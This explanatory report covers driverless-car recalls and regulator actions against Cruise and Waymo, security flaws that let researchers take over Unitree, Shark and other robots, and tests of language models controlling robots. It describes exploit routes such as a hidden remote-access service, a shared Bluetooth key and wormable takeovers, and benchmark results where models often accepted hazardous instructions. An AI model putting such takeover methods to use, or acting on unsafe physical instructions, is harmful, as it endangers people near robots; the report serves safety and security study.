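On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over, as Cruise had programmed it to do after many kinds of collision, and dragged her about six metres at up to 11 kilometres per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Engineers hired by Cruise to study the data found that the software had mistaken the collision for a blow to the side of the car. Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor side impact because it clears the lane, but the car's process model did not include a person underneath it.

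California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were not safe for the public. It also said Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because officials had not seen the dragging in the video the company showed them. Lawyers hired by Cruise later reported that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging.

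Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days after the suspension. On 7 November it recalled the software in 950 cars, with an update that keeps a car still after a collision of this kind. The recall came 36 days after the accident, and for the first three weeks Cruise kept carrying passengers in cars with the same fault. The suspension took the cars off California's roads before a fix was ready, and it might have come sooner if the DMV had known about the dragging from the start. Cruise never resumed its driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

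### How a US vehicle recall works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, does not approve driving software before a company puts it on the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency intervenes when a defect appears.

A recall starts when someone, often the maker, finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA can also investigate, usually beginning with a preliminary evaluation and moving to a longer engineering analysis if the evidence warrants one. It can order a recall, but makers nearly always file one before it does.

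Once the maker has decided that a safety defect exists, it has five working days to send NHTSA a Part 573 report, named after the part of the federal regulations that requires it. The report states how many vehicles are involved, what is wrong with them, how the maker found out and what it will do. In one recall, Waymo's Safety Board made its decision on Friday 24 April 2026. According to NHTSA's acknowledgement, the company's report was dated 1 May, the fifth working day.

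The maker must then notify owners and offer a free remedy, which may be a repair, a replacement or a refund. The maker chooses the remedy, and NHTSA does not normally test it first.

NHTSA follows up on recalls for years. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), its letter acknowledging the same recall, the agency told Waymo to amend its report once it had a final remedy and reminded the company that the law requires eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones. If NHTSA doubts that a remedy works, it can open a recall query, an investigation of the recall itself.

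No step in this sequence automatically takes a vehicle off the road. The report form has a place for advising owners not to drive, but owners may ignore the advice.

### When the maker owns the fleet

Ordinary recalls are slow because owners have to bring their cars to a dealer, and many never do. Waymo owns all its robotaxis and sends them software wirelessly. In its recall reports, it therefore enters "No Owners" and "No Dealers" where another maker would put the dates for sending letters.

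This means the repair can come before the recall. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which concerns school buses, Waymo reported that it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. Its Safety Board did not decide to hold a recall until 2 December. An earlier Waymo filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), dates from May 2025 and covers software the company had replaced the previous November.

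A recall is useful even when the defective software no longer runs on any car, because without it outsiders would know only that the cars had started behaving differently. In the recall filing, the maker commits to a public description of the defect and a date by which it had been removed, and NHTSA can check later incidents against both.

Sending software over the air also spreads mistakes as efficiently as it spreads repairs, and the school-bus defect had arrived in an update.

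### School buses

Waymo programs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' behavior. After the release, some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. In STPA terms, the stop command ended too soon. Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September and knew of 12 traffic citations by mid-November, but no collisions.

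NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The federal rules that require robotaxi companies to report crashes do not cover a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone. Much of the later evidence came from the school district in Austin, Texas, which documented 19 violations. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving during the hours the district had requested and whether it planned a recall.

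Waymo agreed to the recall but not to the pause. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company thought its update had made the cars better than human drivers at stopping for buses. The district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November. Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the update, which took 12 days to reach the whole fleet. But CBT News' *waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in texas* mentions another incident on 1 December, by which time every car had the update.

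The best-documented later incident had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't order a recall, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the stopped bus, one of them following the Waymo. Nobody was hurt.

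If this preliminary account holds up, the car acted correctly until an agent gave it the wrong answer. The December remedy was a change to the car's software that could not correct an agent's mistake. Waymo could program its cars to ignore a "No" when their cameras detect a stop arm, but a car queries an agent only when its software has low confidence in what it has detected. Better training for the agents, or a second opinion before a car passes a possible school bus, seems more promising.

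On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

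Both statements can be true, and neither establishes whether the remedy worked. Cars with the defect were on the road for about two months before the fix, and the period after it was much longer. Suppose the cars passed 20 buses illegally in those two months and 30 in the next six months of school. Most incidents would have come after the fix, although the monthly rate had halved. Thirty more would still be a poor result for a remedy meant to remove the behaviour. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the real numbers are not public. Waymo's count of citations is also a weak measure, because the first case Waymo identified, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation, and schools are closed for much of the summer.

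### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo restricted its fleet the same day. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described the restrictions as weather-related controls and map changes that keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding is likely.

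The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and in May Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy. NHTSA accepted the restrictions as an interim one.

Operating limits of this kind can protect people before engineers understand a fault. Waymo only had to know that its cars mishandled floods on fast roads to keep them off those roads in bad weather. But it had to predict where the floods would be. A weather forecast would not show a flood from a burst water main on a dry day, and a car that met one would still be running the old software.

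### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's trouble with roadworks shows how hard it can be to decide when to lift such limits. In April 2026 its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving and then relaxed the limits after improving how the cars got information about closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles.

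Waymo gave two explanations in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. A car swerving away from a lorry, for example, might treat a coned-off lane as free space. The new software was meant to correct both faults and to slow a car when it detected a possible construction zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one.

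Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the return to 29 July, starting in Phoenix. Waymo's filing is the better source for when the cars returned to freeways, and the later date may be when passengers could ride in them.

By autumn Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three are the most worrying because Waymo had already tightened its limits on 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the filings. A limit that keeps cars away from particular closures works only if the company knows about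 them. Waymo added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November and soon had no driverless cars on any US freeway, so it no longer needed to know where the freeway closures were.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned the closed lanes, for which it had no permanent remedy yet. The other involved a car that had stopped in May for a police officer directing traffic by hand. The car had recognised the officer's signal but stopped following it when passing vehicles blocked the officer from view, and it drove into the junction and hit another vehicle. Waymo had finished updating the fleet for this fault on 6 November.

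Waymo reported the closed-lane incidents as a new defect, so it may have found causes that the June update did not address. The danger to road workers is much the same either way. A recall remedy only has to correct the defect as the maker describes it, so if that description is too narrow, similar accidents can continue after every car has the fix.

### Withdrawing permission

On 11 November 2026, without waiting for another remedy, California's DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order followed two incidents described by Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer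 swerved in front of it to slow it down.

An order like this shifts the burden of proof to the maker. During a recall the maker may keep operating while it prepares a remedy, and NHTSA must gather evidence if it thinks the remedy inadequate. Under the DMV's order Waymo stays off the freeways until it shows that its cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

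The DMV's order was also narrower than the one it gave Cruise. Waymo can continue on surface streets, according to Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Freedom Bunker reports that rules the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 let it restrict part of a company's operations. This power makes it easier to act quickly, because officials don't have to decide whether a week of problems on freeways justifies suspending the company's whole service.

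The DMV's authority, however, ends at the state line. Waymo chose to suspend freeway driving in its other markets, but a less careful company might have kept driving on freeways in Arizona until a regulator there objected.

In April 2026, after the Wuhan stoppage, China suspended new licences for level 4 vehicles nationwide, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). dnoticias.pt's *China retoma licenças para 'robotáxis' após incidente em Wuhan* reports that companies could not add cars to their fleets, start pilot projects or enter new cities. This kept fleets from growing while officials reviewed their safety, but it did not ground the cars already on the road in other cities. Separately, Baidu's cars in Wuhan stopped taking passengers the day after the stoppage.

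Chinese cities gradually began issuing robotaxi permits again after the review ended in late June, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). In late October the electric car maker Xpeng announced a licence to carry paying passengers in driverless taxis in Guangzhou, as China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) reports. Baidu has returned to Wuhan more cautiously. FintecDaily found in September that Baidu's cars were running mainly in outlying districts, where some customers waited a long time without getting one.

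Permits resumed without a public explanation of the stoppage. Regulators may have learned the cause during the review, but the public can't judge whether the fault is gone. A US recall would at least have produced a description of the defect and a chronology, if the company or NHTSA had classed the fault as a safety defect. The strongest arrangement would combine a permit that officials can suspend at once with a public filing that explains why they restored it.

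### Recalling a robot that somebody has bought

A humanoid robot in a shop or a living room usually needs no operating permit, so officials have no permit to withdraw. They have to rely on product safety law, which takes less account of machines that move by themselves.

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission covers products for use in homes, schools and recreation. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it to the commission within 24 hours. If the company resists a recall, the commission must hold a formal hearing before it can order a repair, replacement or refund, so it negotiates most recalls. It can warn the public in the meantime. The commission generally does not cover robots made for factories. The federal workplace safety agency can make an employer take a dangerous machine out of use, but it cannot make the manufacturer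 recall the other machines of the same model.

European authorities have wider powers. The General Product Safety Regulation, in force for consumer products since December 2024, lets them order a recall and normally entitles buyers to choose between at least two of three remedies: repair, replacement or refund. It also allows for repairs that consumers can safely make themselves, including free software updates. For machines sold to businesses, the EU's market surveillance rules let authorities require that products be recalled from end users, which can include factories.

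Under either system, regulators generally cannot make a private owner accept an update. An owner may keep a robot offline for privacy, may have rewritten its software for research, or may refuse an update that makes it slower. Suppose a maker has sold 10,000 robots, 85 per cent are online and nine in ten of those accept the fix. That leaves 2,350 unfixed. If the maker has contact details for 60 per cent of these owners and half of them respond, 1,645 robots, or about one in six, still have the defect. Waymo would have no unfixed cars in this situation because it owns its whole fleet.

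A maker can apply more pressure if it controls the software. After some of Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phones caught fire in 2016, the company sent out an update that stopped the remaining phones in the United States from charging. The mobile network Verizon at first refused to pass it on, because a customer might need the phone in an emergency. The same method would suit many robots, since one that can't recharge stops within hours. But it could strand care home patients who depend on a robot to lift them, and it has no effect on a robot that has been offline since before the maker sent the update.

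The maker may also have gone out of business. In December 2024 Embodied, a US company that made a companion robot for children called Moxie, announced that it was shutting down and that the robots would probably stop working because they depended on its servers. That upset the children but posed little physical danger. A robot that runs entirely on its own computer is harder to deal with, because it keeps moving after the company closes. An importer or retailer may still owe the buyer a remedy, but is unlikely to be able to write a software fix. Robots commonly accept only software signed with the maker's secret key, which helps keep intruders out but also blocks anyone else who wants to repair an abandoned model. A law could require makers to deposit the key and the source code with a third party, who would release them if the company failed. The third party would then have to guard a key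 that could be used to install software on every robot of that model.

Any recall also depends on knowing which machines exist. China has started to give humanoids individual identity codes, and reportedly more than 28,000 robots had one by June 2026. China shipped 40,000 or more robots in the first half of that year. If both counts cover the same kinds of robot, at least about 12,000 had no code, although some of those may have gone abroad.

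A code can identify a robot's maker and model, as a vehicle identification number does for a car. The code is more useful for a recall if its record also includes the current owner and software version, and if somebody updates the record when the robot changes hands. A regulator could then see how many robots still had a known defect and write to their owners. Stopping a robot that is already moving dangerously still requires an emergency stop and somebody close enough to use it. If a robot no longer accepts updates, somebody has to repair it or disconnect its battery in person.

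## Robots taken over through security flaws

To change a robot's software remotely, its manufacturer needs a channel into the robot, and an intruder may be able to use the same channel. Since 2025, security researchers have shown several ways to take over robots made by Unitree.

Researchers concentrate on Unitree partly because its robots are affordable and easy to obtain, as Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. The number of known flaws is therefore weak evidence that Unitree's robots are less secure than its rivals'. Security does vary a lot between makers, according to the survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), which calls Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot a widely accepted benchmark.

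### The remote access service in the Go1

The Unitree Go1 is a robot dog that came in three versions, priced from $2,500 to $8,500. In March 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that it contained an undocumented remote access service called CloudSail. All three versions had it, according to CyberInsider's *Remote access backdoor discovered in Chinese robot dog Unitree Go1*. The service started when the dog was switched on and opened a connection that could pass through a home or office firewall.

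Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!) reported in *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) that the CloudSail remote access service on Unitree's Go1 robot dog gave complete remote control to the maker "and anyone in possession of the correct API key". An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to prove it has permission. An intruder could also use the dog to reach other devices on its network.

ZME Science's *These robot dogs kept going viral on social media* notes that the researchers did not say whether Unitree had done this deliberately. An innocent explanation is plausible, since companies commonly use CloudSail to connect to hard-to-reach equipment. But Unitree did not tell owners about the service or let them refuse it.

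Unitree revoked the known key two days after the researchers went public. It could act quickly because the fix required no changes to the robot dogs. But revoking the key left the service installed, so the danger would return if Unitree issued another. AHA! advises owners to disable the service themselves.

### A flaw that could spread between robots

Owners connect Unitree's later robots to Wi-Fi using Bluetooth, a short-range radio. Makris, Finisterre and Konstantin Severov found that the robots did not properly check the set-up messages they received. The messages were encrypted, but every robot used the same built-in key. Someone within Bluetooth range could gain full control of the robot's computer.

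When AHA! published *CVE-2025-35027*, the flaw affected every Go2 and B2 robot dog and every G1 and H1 humanoid with current firmware (the robot's built-in software). *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) also lists the R1 humanoid as affected.

The researchers also said the flaw was "wormable", meaning that one infected robot could find and infect others nearby without human help. This is technically credible, because the robot has the radio and computer needed to spread the infection. But their published demonstration only restarted a robot. The quadruped survey says more cautiously that the attack "could potentially become wormable", and TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* points out that actual spread would depend on how owners configure and update their robots.

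A rough calculation shows how updates can stop an outbreak. Suppose each infected robot comes within range of six others before somebody removes the malware, and the attack works on every robot without the fix. The outbreak grows only if each infected robot infects more than one other on average, so it dies out once more than five-sixths of the robots have the fix. Robots in separate homes may never come within range of each other, but dozens in one warehouse would.

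The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025. IEEE Spectrum reports that the company stopped replying in July, and the researchers published the flaw on 20 September. Nine days later Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Makris was particularly worried about police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2. He said they had ignored his attempts to warn them.

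Unitree seems to have fixed the flaw in later firmware. *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, lists affected versions only up to 1.4.4 for the humanoids and 1.1.8 for the dogs. Those could be the last versions anyone tested, but the next set of flaws gives another reason to think Unitree has removed the shared key from at least one model.

### A separate key for each robot

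In August 2026 security researcher Olivier Laflamme described two new ways to take over the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's G1 humanoid. One required access to the robot's network. The other began over Bluetooth and required a key that unlocked only one robot, so Unitree had apparently stopped relying on the shared key.

Unitree's cloud service would give a robot's key to anyone with a free account. Paganini (2026) explains in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that the service never checked whether the account holder owned the robot. An intruder with the key could use further flaws to take full control. Laflamme warned that the intruder could then switch off collision detection in a machine weighing about 41 kilograms.

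Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that the researcher reproduced the flaws on four robots but tested the spread from robot to robot on only two, in the same room.

Unitree responded much better this time. It added the ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published, and paid him at least $5,000. He called the cooperation close to ideal. The check blocked access to other people's robots but left flaws in the robot's own software. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm on 28 August that any firmware fixed them. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), published in December, says Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. That version reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not checked it.

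An unauthorised person could also alter a Unitree update and the robot would still accept it as genuine, according to *CVE-2026-1442*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The flaw appeared to affect every model Unitree was selling in February 2026. The entry lists no fixed version, but it states that there was no publicly documented way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge.

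### Demonstrations and known attacks

All the Unitree takeovers described above were demonstrations by researchers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rates the possible technical impact of the Go1 flaw as "total" but puts exploitation only at the proof-of-concept stage, in an assessment reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2025-2894 (GCVE-0-2025-2894)* (2025). At GEEKCon, a hacking event in Shanghai, researchers used voice commands and short-range radio to hijack robots and spread the attack to others nearby.

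A remote hacker made Ecovacs robot vacuums broadcast obscenities and racial slurs, according to Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI*. The vacuums were too small to do much physical harm, but the hacker was controlling machines inside people's homes.

Recorded Future sells security services, and it overstates at least one finding. It says researchers found the G1 secretly sending audio and video to outside servers. The researchers, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, recorded ten minutes of reports that the robot sent every five minutes without notifying the operator. These contained battery levels, joint readings and software status. The researchers also saw that the robot had audio and video channels, but said they could not confirm that it was sending those recordings out.

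Their paper calls the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, and a companion assessment, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), gives it a B+. A table in the paper lists the G1 as having no hard-coded secrets, which contradicts the paper's main finding of a hard-coded key shared by the whole fleet. The paper also recommends AI-powered defences of the kind that Alias Robotics develops. The shared key is still well supported, since IEEE Spectrum reports that Makris had published it.

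Few attacks are known, but that may change, and owners may have missed some that have already happened. In December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database that contains 255 records of flaws in robots. Modern Robotics reports that about half have confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90 per cent of flaws in AI software. Some of the others may have undocumented fixes.

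### Why a maker's remote access is hard to give up

Suppose a maker has sold 10,000 robots and discovers a fault that can make them swing an arm at people. If the maker has no remote channel to the robots, 20 technicians who each repair five a day will need 100 days to fix them all. With a remote channel, the maker can stop every connected robot within minutes and send a software fix when one is ready.

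To stop or update its robots remotely, a maker needs each robot to obey a distant computer without waiting for its owner's approval. The robot can identify the sender only by checking some proof of identity, such as a key, so anyone who obtains that proof can control the robots as the maker does. A thief could stop all 10,000 robots in a fleet or install software designed to make them swing their arms. Remote access becomes more useful to the maker and more attractive to thieves as more robots are connected.

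Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an intruder could also lock the maker out by installing software that stops a robot from accepting new firmware. The maker would then have to send technicians to the robots while the intruder still controlled them.

Removing the channel prevents this kind of mass takeover but brings back the 100 days of visits. It also leaves the robot open to nearby attackers, who can exploit Bluetooth flaws without an internet connection. Mayoral-Vilches suggests that owners turn off Bluetooth and connect Unitree robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. This is good advice for a laboratory that watches its robots closely, but a robot with no route to the internet can't receive the maker's stop command or security fixes, and an isolated network protects it only while intruders stay off that network. The Go2 robot dog, for example, does not authenticate commands from its local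 network, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27509*.

Makers can reduce the conflict by separating the power to stop robots from the power to steer or reprogram them. An attacker who takes over a channel that carries only a stop command can freeze the robots but can't make them attack anyone. This gives the attacker much less power, though freezing can still be dangerous, as the robotaxis in Wuhan showed, and a standing humanoid may fall.

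### Protecting the channel

Signed updates protect a robot against forged software. The maker uses a secret key to compute a signature from the update's contents. The robot holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one. If anyone alters the update, the check fails. Encryption alone hides an update's contents, but it doesn't prove that the update came from the maker if intruders can find the encryption key, as they could with Unitree's updates.

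A valid signature shows that an update was signed with the maker's key, but it doesn't show that the update is safe. The maker can sign a faulty update, and a thief who steals the key can sign anything. Keeping the key on an offline computer and requiring two employees to use it together reduces the risk of theft but slows down urgent fixes. An intruder may also install an old, genuinely signed version with a known flaw, unless the robot blocks downgrades. Signing doesn't help if the intruder exploits a flaw in software already running, as Laflamme did.

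Giving each robot its own key limits the damage when somebody extracts one, but the maker's servers must also restrict what each key can do. A researcher known as tokay0 bought a Shark robot vacuum and extracted its digital certificate, which works like an individual key. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026) reports that the certificate's permissions covered other vacuums in the same region of Amazon's cloud. He used the certificate to control a second vacuum he owned and watch its camera feed.

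In 24 hours the researcher saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region. About 674,000 of those devices replied in a way he took as a sign that they could run such commands, though he did not test them. Amazon offers an automatic check that flags permissions this broad as critical, so the maker could have found the mistake easily. The flaw had to be fixed on the maker's servers, as Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* explains, and owners could only disconnect their vacuums while they waited. The researcher recorded the flaw as fixed on 20 July 2026, more than four months after he first contacted the company.

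An independent stop circuit, such as a button that cuts power to the motors, protects people even if an intruder controls the robot's computer. A stop that is only a software command is much weaker. Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use, has flaws that let someone on its internal Wi-Fi steer it and send its emergency stop command. Another flaw lets an attacker cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control. Modern Robotics reports that an advisory from INCIBE listed no fix.

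An attacker could also jam a separate radio emergency stop, or trigger it if it lacks its own authentication. Even an emergency stop button on the robot's body may leave the cameras and microphones on when it cuts power to the motors. It also doesn't remove the intruder's software, which may run again when the robot restarts.

Local consent means the robot accepts a remote session only after someone beside it approves, for instance by turning a key that connects the remote service for half an hour. This would have made the Go1's service visible to its owners and kept it closed most of the time. The switch should be physical, because an intruder who controls the computer could fake an approval on a screen. People may approve requests out of habit, and if the robot is swinging its arms, nobody will want to approach it to give the maker access.

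For that reason, most robots should require the owner's consent for steering and new software but not for stopping. The maker can then halt a dangerous fleet at once, and owners can approve each repair afterwards. The 10,000 robots might stand idle for days while their owners respond. Recorded Future advises operators to work out in advance what it would cost to take their robots offline. A care home that has done this will have enough staff or hoists to keep its lifting robots off until they are safe.

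## Robots steered by language models

The takeovers of Unitree's robots depended on flaws in keys, radios and servers. A robot steered by a language model can do harm even when all three are secure, because the model may misread the scene or follow an instruction that a sensible person would refuse. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from huge amounts of it, and many now accept pictures as well.

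### From an instruction to a movement

A developer can put a language model in charge of a robot by sending the model camera images, an instruction and a list of the commands the robot accepts. The model replies in text, and ordinary software converts the reply into a command. In the simulation in *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), the model chooses one of 16 actions, such as moving four metres ahead, turning 30 degrees or waiting a second. The robot performs the action, the camera takes new pictures and the cycle repeats.

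This is too slow for guiding fingers around a handle, so Google DeepMind divides the work between two models. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a reasoning model that watches the room, plans the steps and checks progress. A second model, a vision-language-action model, turns pictures and words into motor control. If somebody asks the humanoid Apollo 2 to put a watering can in a bin on the bottom shelf, it walks to the table, picks up the can and carries it to the bin. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the reasoning model can work out the next step while the robot is still performing the last one.

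A simpler and much faster program usually runs beneath the models. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) compares a drone's flight controller to the part of the human brain that keeps a sleeper breathing. The controller sends commands directly to the motors and holds the drone level without input from the pilot, so the drone can hover while a language model is still generating its answer.

Language models can be slow to respond. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by the chip maker NVIDIA in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, completed far more tasks than a specialised action model but took about 285 times as long per call. Some researchers nevertheless put a language model directly in the control loop. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* finds that small open models used this way navigate well but are poor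 at following the protocol and ending the task.

In STPA terms, a language model is another controller, and its process model is whatever it has inferred from the images and text it receives.

### Project Fetch

In August 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked eight of its researchers to make two robot dogs fetch a beach ball within a day. None of the eight was a robotics expert. The company split them at random into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, November 2025).

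In the first of three phases, the teams steered the dogs with the manufacturer's controller. In the second, they had to connect their own computers, read the dog's camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program to drive the dog. In the third, they had to make the dog find and fetch the ball without human steering.

The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both finished, the Claude team took about half as long. Its greatest advantage was in connecting to the robot dog and its sensors. The team without Claude gave up on the easiest method after reading incorrect claims online, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. Once connected, that team wrote its driving program faster than the Claude team did, although the program was harder to use. Neither team's dog could fetch the ball by itself, though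 the Claude team's dog could find the ball and push it around.

That team also nearly caused an accident. It told its dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the dog and switched it off before it hit anything. Anthropic attributes the error to human arithmetic, though Claude had written most of the program. In STPA terms, the command lasted too long. A rule that stopped the dog short of obstacles would have prevented the near miss, whoever had made the error.

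With only two teams, one unusually good or bad programmer could account for much of the difference. Anthropic acknowledges that the volunteers used Claude every day at work, so taking it away probably slowed them more than it would slow people who had never had it. But the organisers' hint helped the slower team, which made the gap look smaller. The experiment is decent evidence that Claude helps novices get an unfamiliar robot working, but the factor of two is very uncertain.

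In a follow-up of the same name, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, without a human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the dog, typed the first prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to start the next task. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the team without Claude took 361 minutes and the team with Claude took 181. Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes and 35 seconds over three trials. It wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

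The comparison doesn't show that the model outperforms experts, because an engineer who knew the dog would surely have beaten both human teams too. The model also still failed to fetch the ball. It could walk the dog round behind the ball but couldn't correct its pushes well enough to bring it back, though a researcher with more robotics experience managed to program the dog to do so.

Tests with a drone gave similar results. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* reports tests by the company Andon Labs in which 15 models from three developers wrote software to fly a small drone around an office and follow a person. People working with coding agents set a baseline for five subtasks. In simulation, Claude Fable 5, the best of the models, matched that baseline on four subtasks in its best runs but on only three on average. On the real drone, the model's map of the office was wrong, and it flew at a wall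 it had mistaken for a doorway.

Until recently, connecting a model to a robot it had never used generally required a specialist. For off-the-shelf robots, the model can now do most of this work in minutes, which removes one practical barrier to models controlling robots. In these experiments, a person started the work and approved the commands, so they are evidence of capability but don't show that a model would take over a robot unasked.

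### Tests of physical judgement

Barez (2026) points out in *AI robots can go rogue* that the safety of a robot's action depends much more on context than the safety of a chatbot's answer. A chatbot can refuse to explain how to build a bomb no matter who asks, but tilting a kettle is the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A model that controls a robot therefore has to judge the scene as well as the request.

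In SafeAgentBench, an early test of 750 simulated household tasks from 2024, models rejected only 5 to 10 per cent of hazardous instructions, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026).

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark helps to separate knowing about a danger from acting on that knowledge. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., 2025) describes its second version, in which some questions are based on injury reports from American hospitals. In one report, a three-year-old had put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to predict the most likely injury, its severity and whether a proposed action, such as alerting the grandmother, would reduce the risk. Other questions use short generated videos of accidents about to happen. Human raters supplied the correct answers.

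Another part of the benchmark gives the model a picture and a robot's physical limits, such as being unable to lift more than 20 kilograms. The model must point to the objects the robot can safely handle, and it fails if it points to any object outside those limits.

The best models of September 2025 identified the likely injury from a written description 92.3 per cent of the time on average. They did worse at judging the effects of actions, with a top score of 74 per cent. On video, GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks fell by 40 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1's by 27 per cent. On the pictures with physical limits, the models broke the rule in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. They seem to have been able to identify what hurts people but often failed to apply this to a particular robot and the objects in front of it.

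Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on just 200 further examples of such limits, and it broke the rule less often than any of the major models. Part of the problem may therefore be too little training on such limits. But the training examples came from the same automated process as the test questions, so the improvement may not carry over to a real kitchen.

In July 2026 Google DeepMind added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a model that supervises a robot's action model. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the supervisor should refuse tasks that exceed the robot's limits and trigger a protective stop if hardware fails or a person comes too close. It should also keep the action model from attempting tasks it is unlikely to complete, and ask a human when an instruction is unclear. Hansen and Xu report that the company's new planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, did better than its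 predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people. It also halted a humanoid when someone came near, and resumed work once the area was clear.

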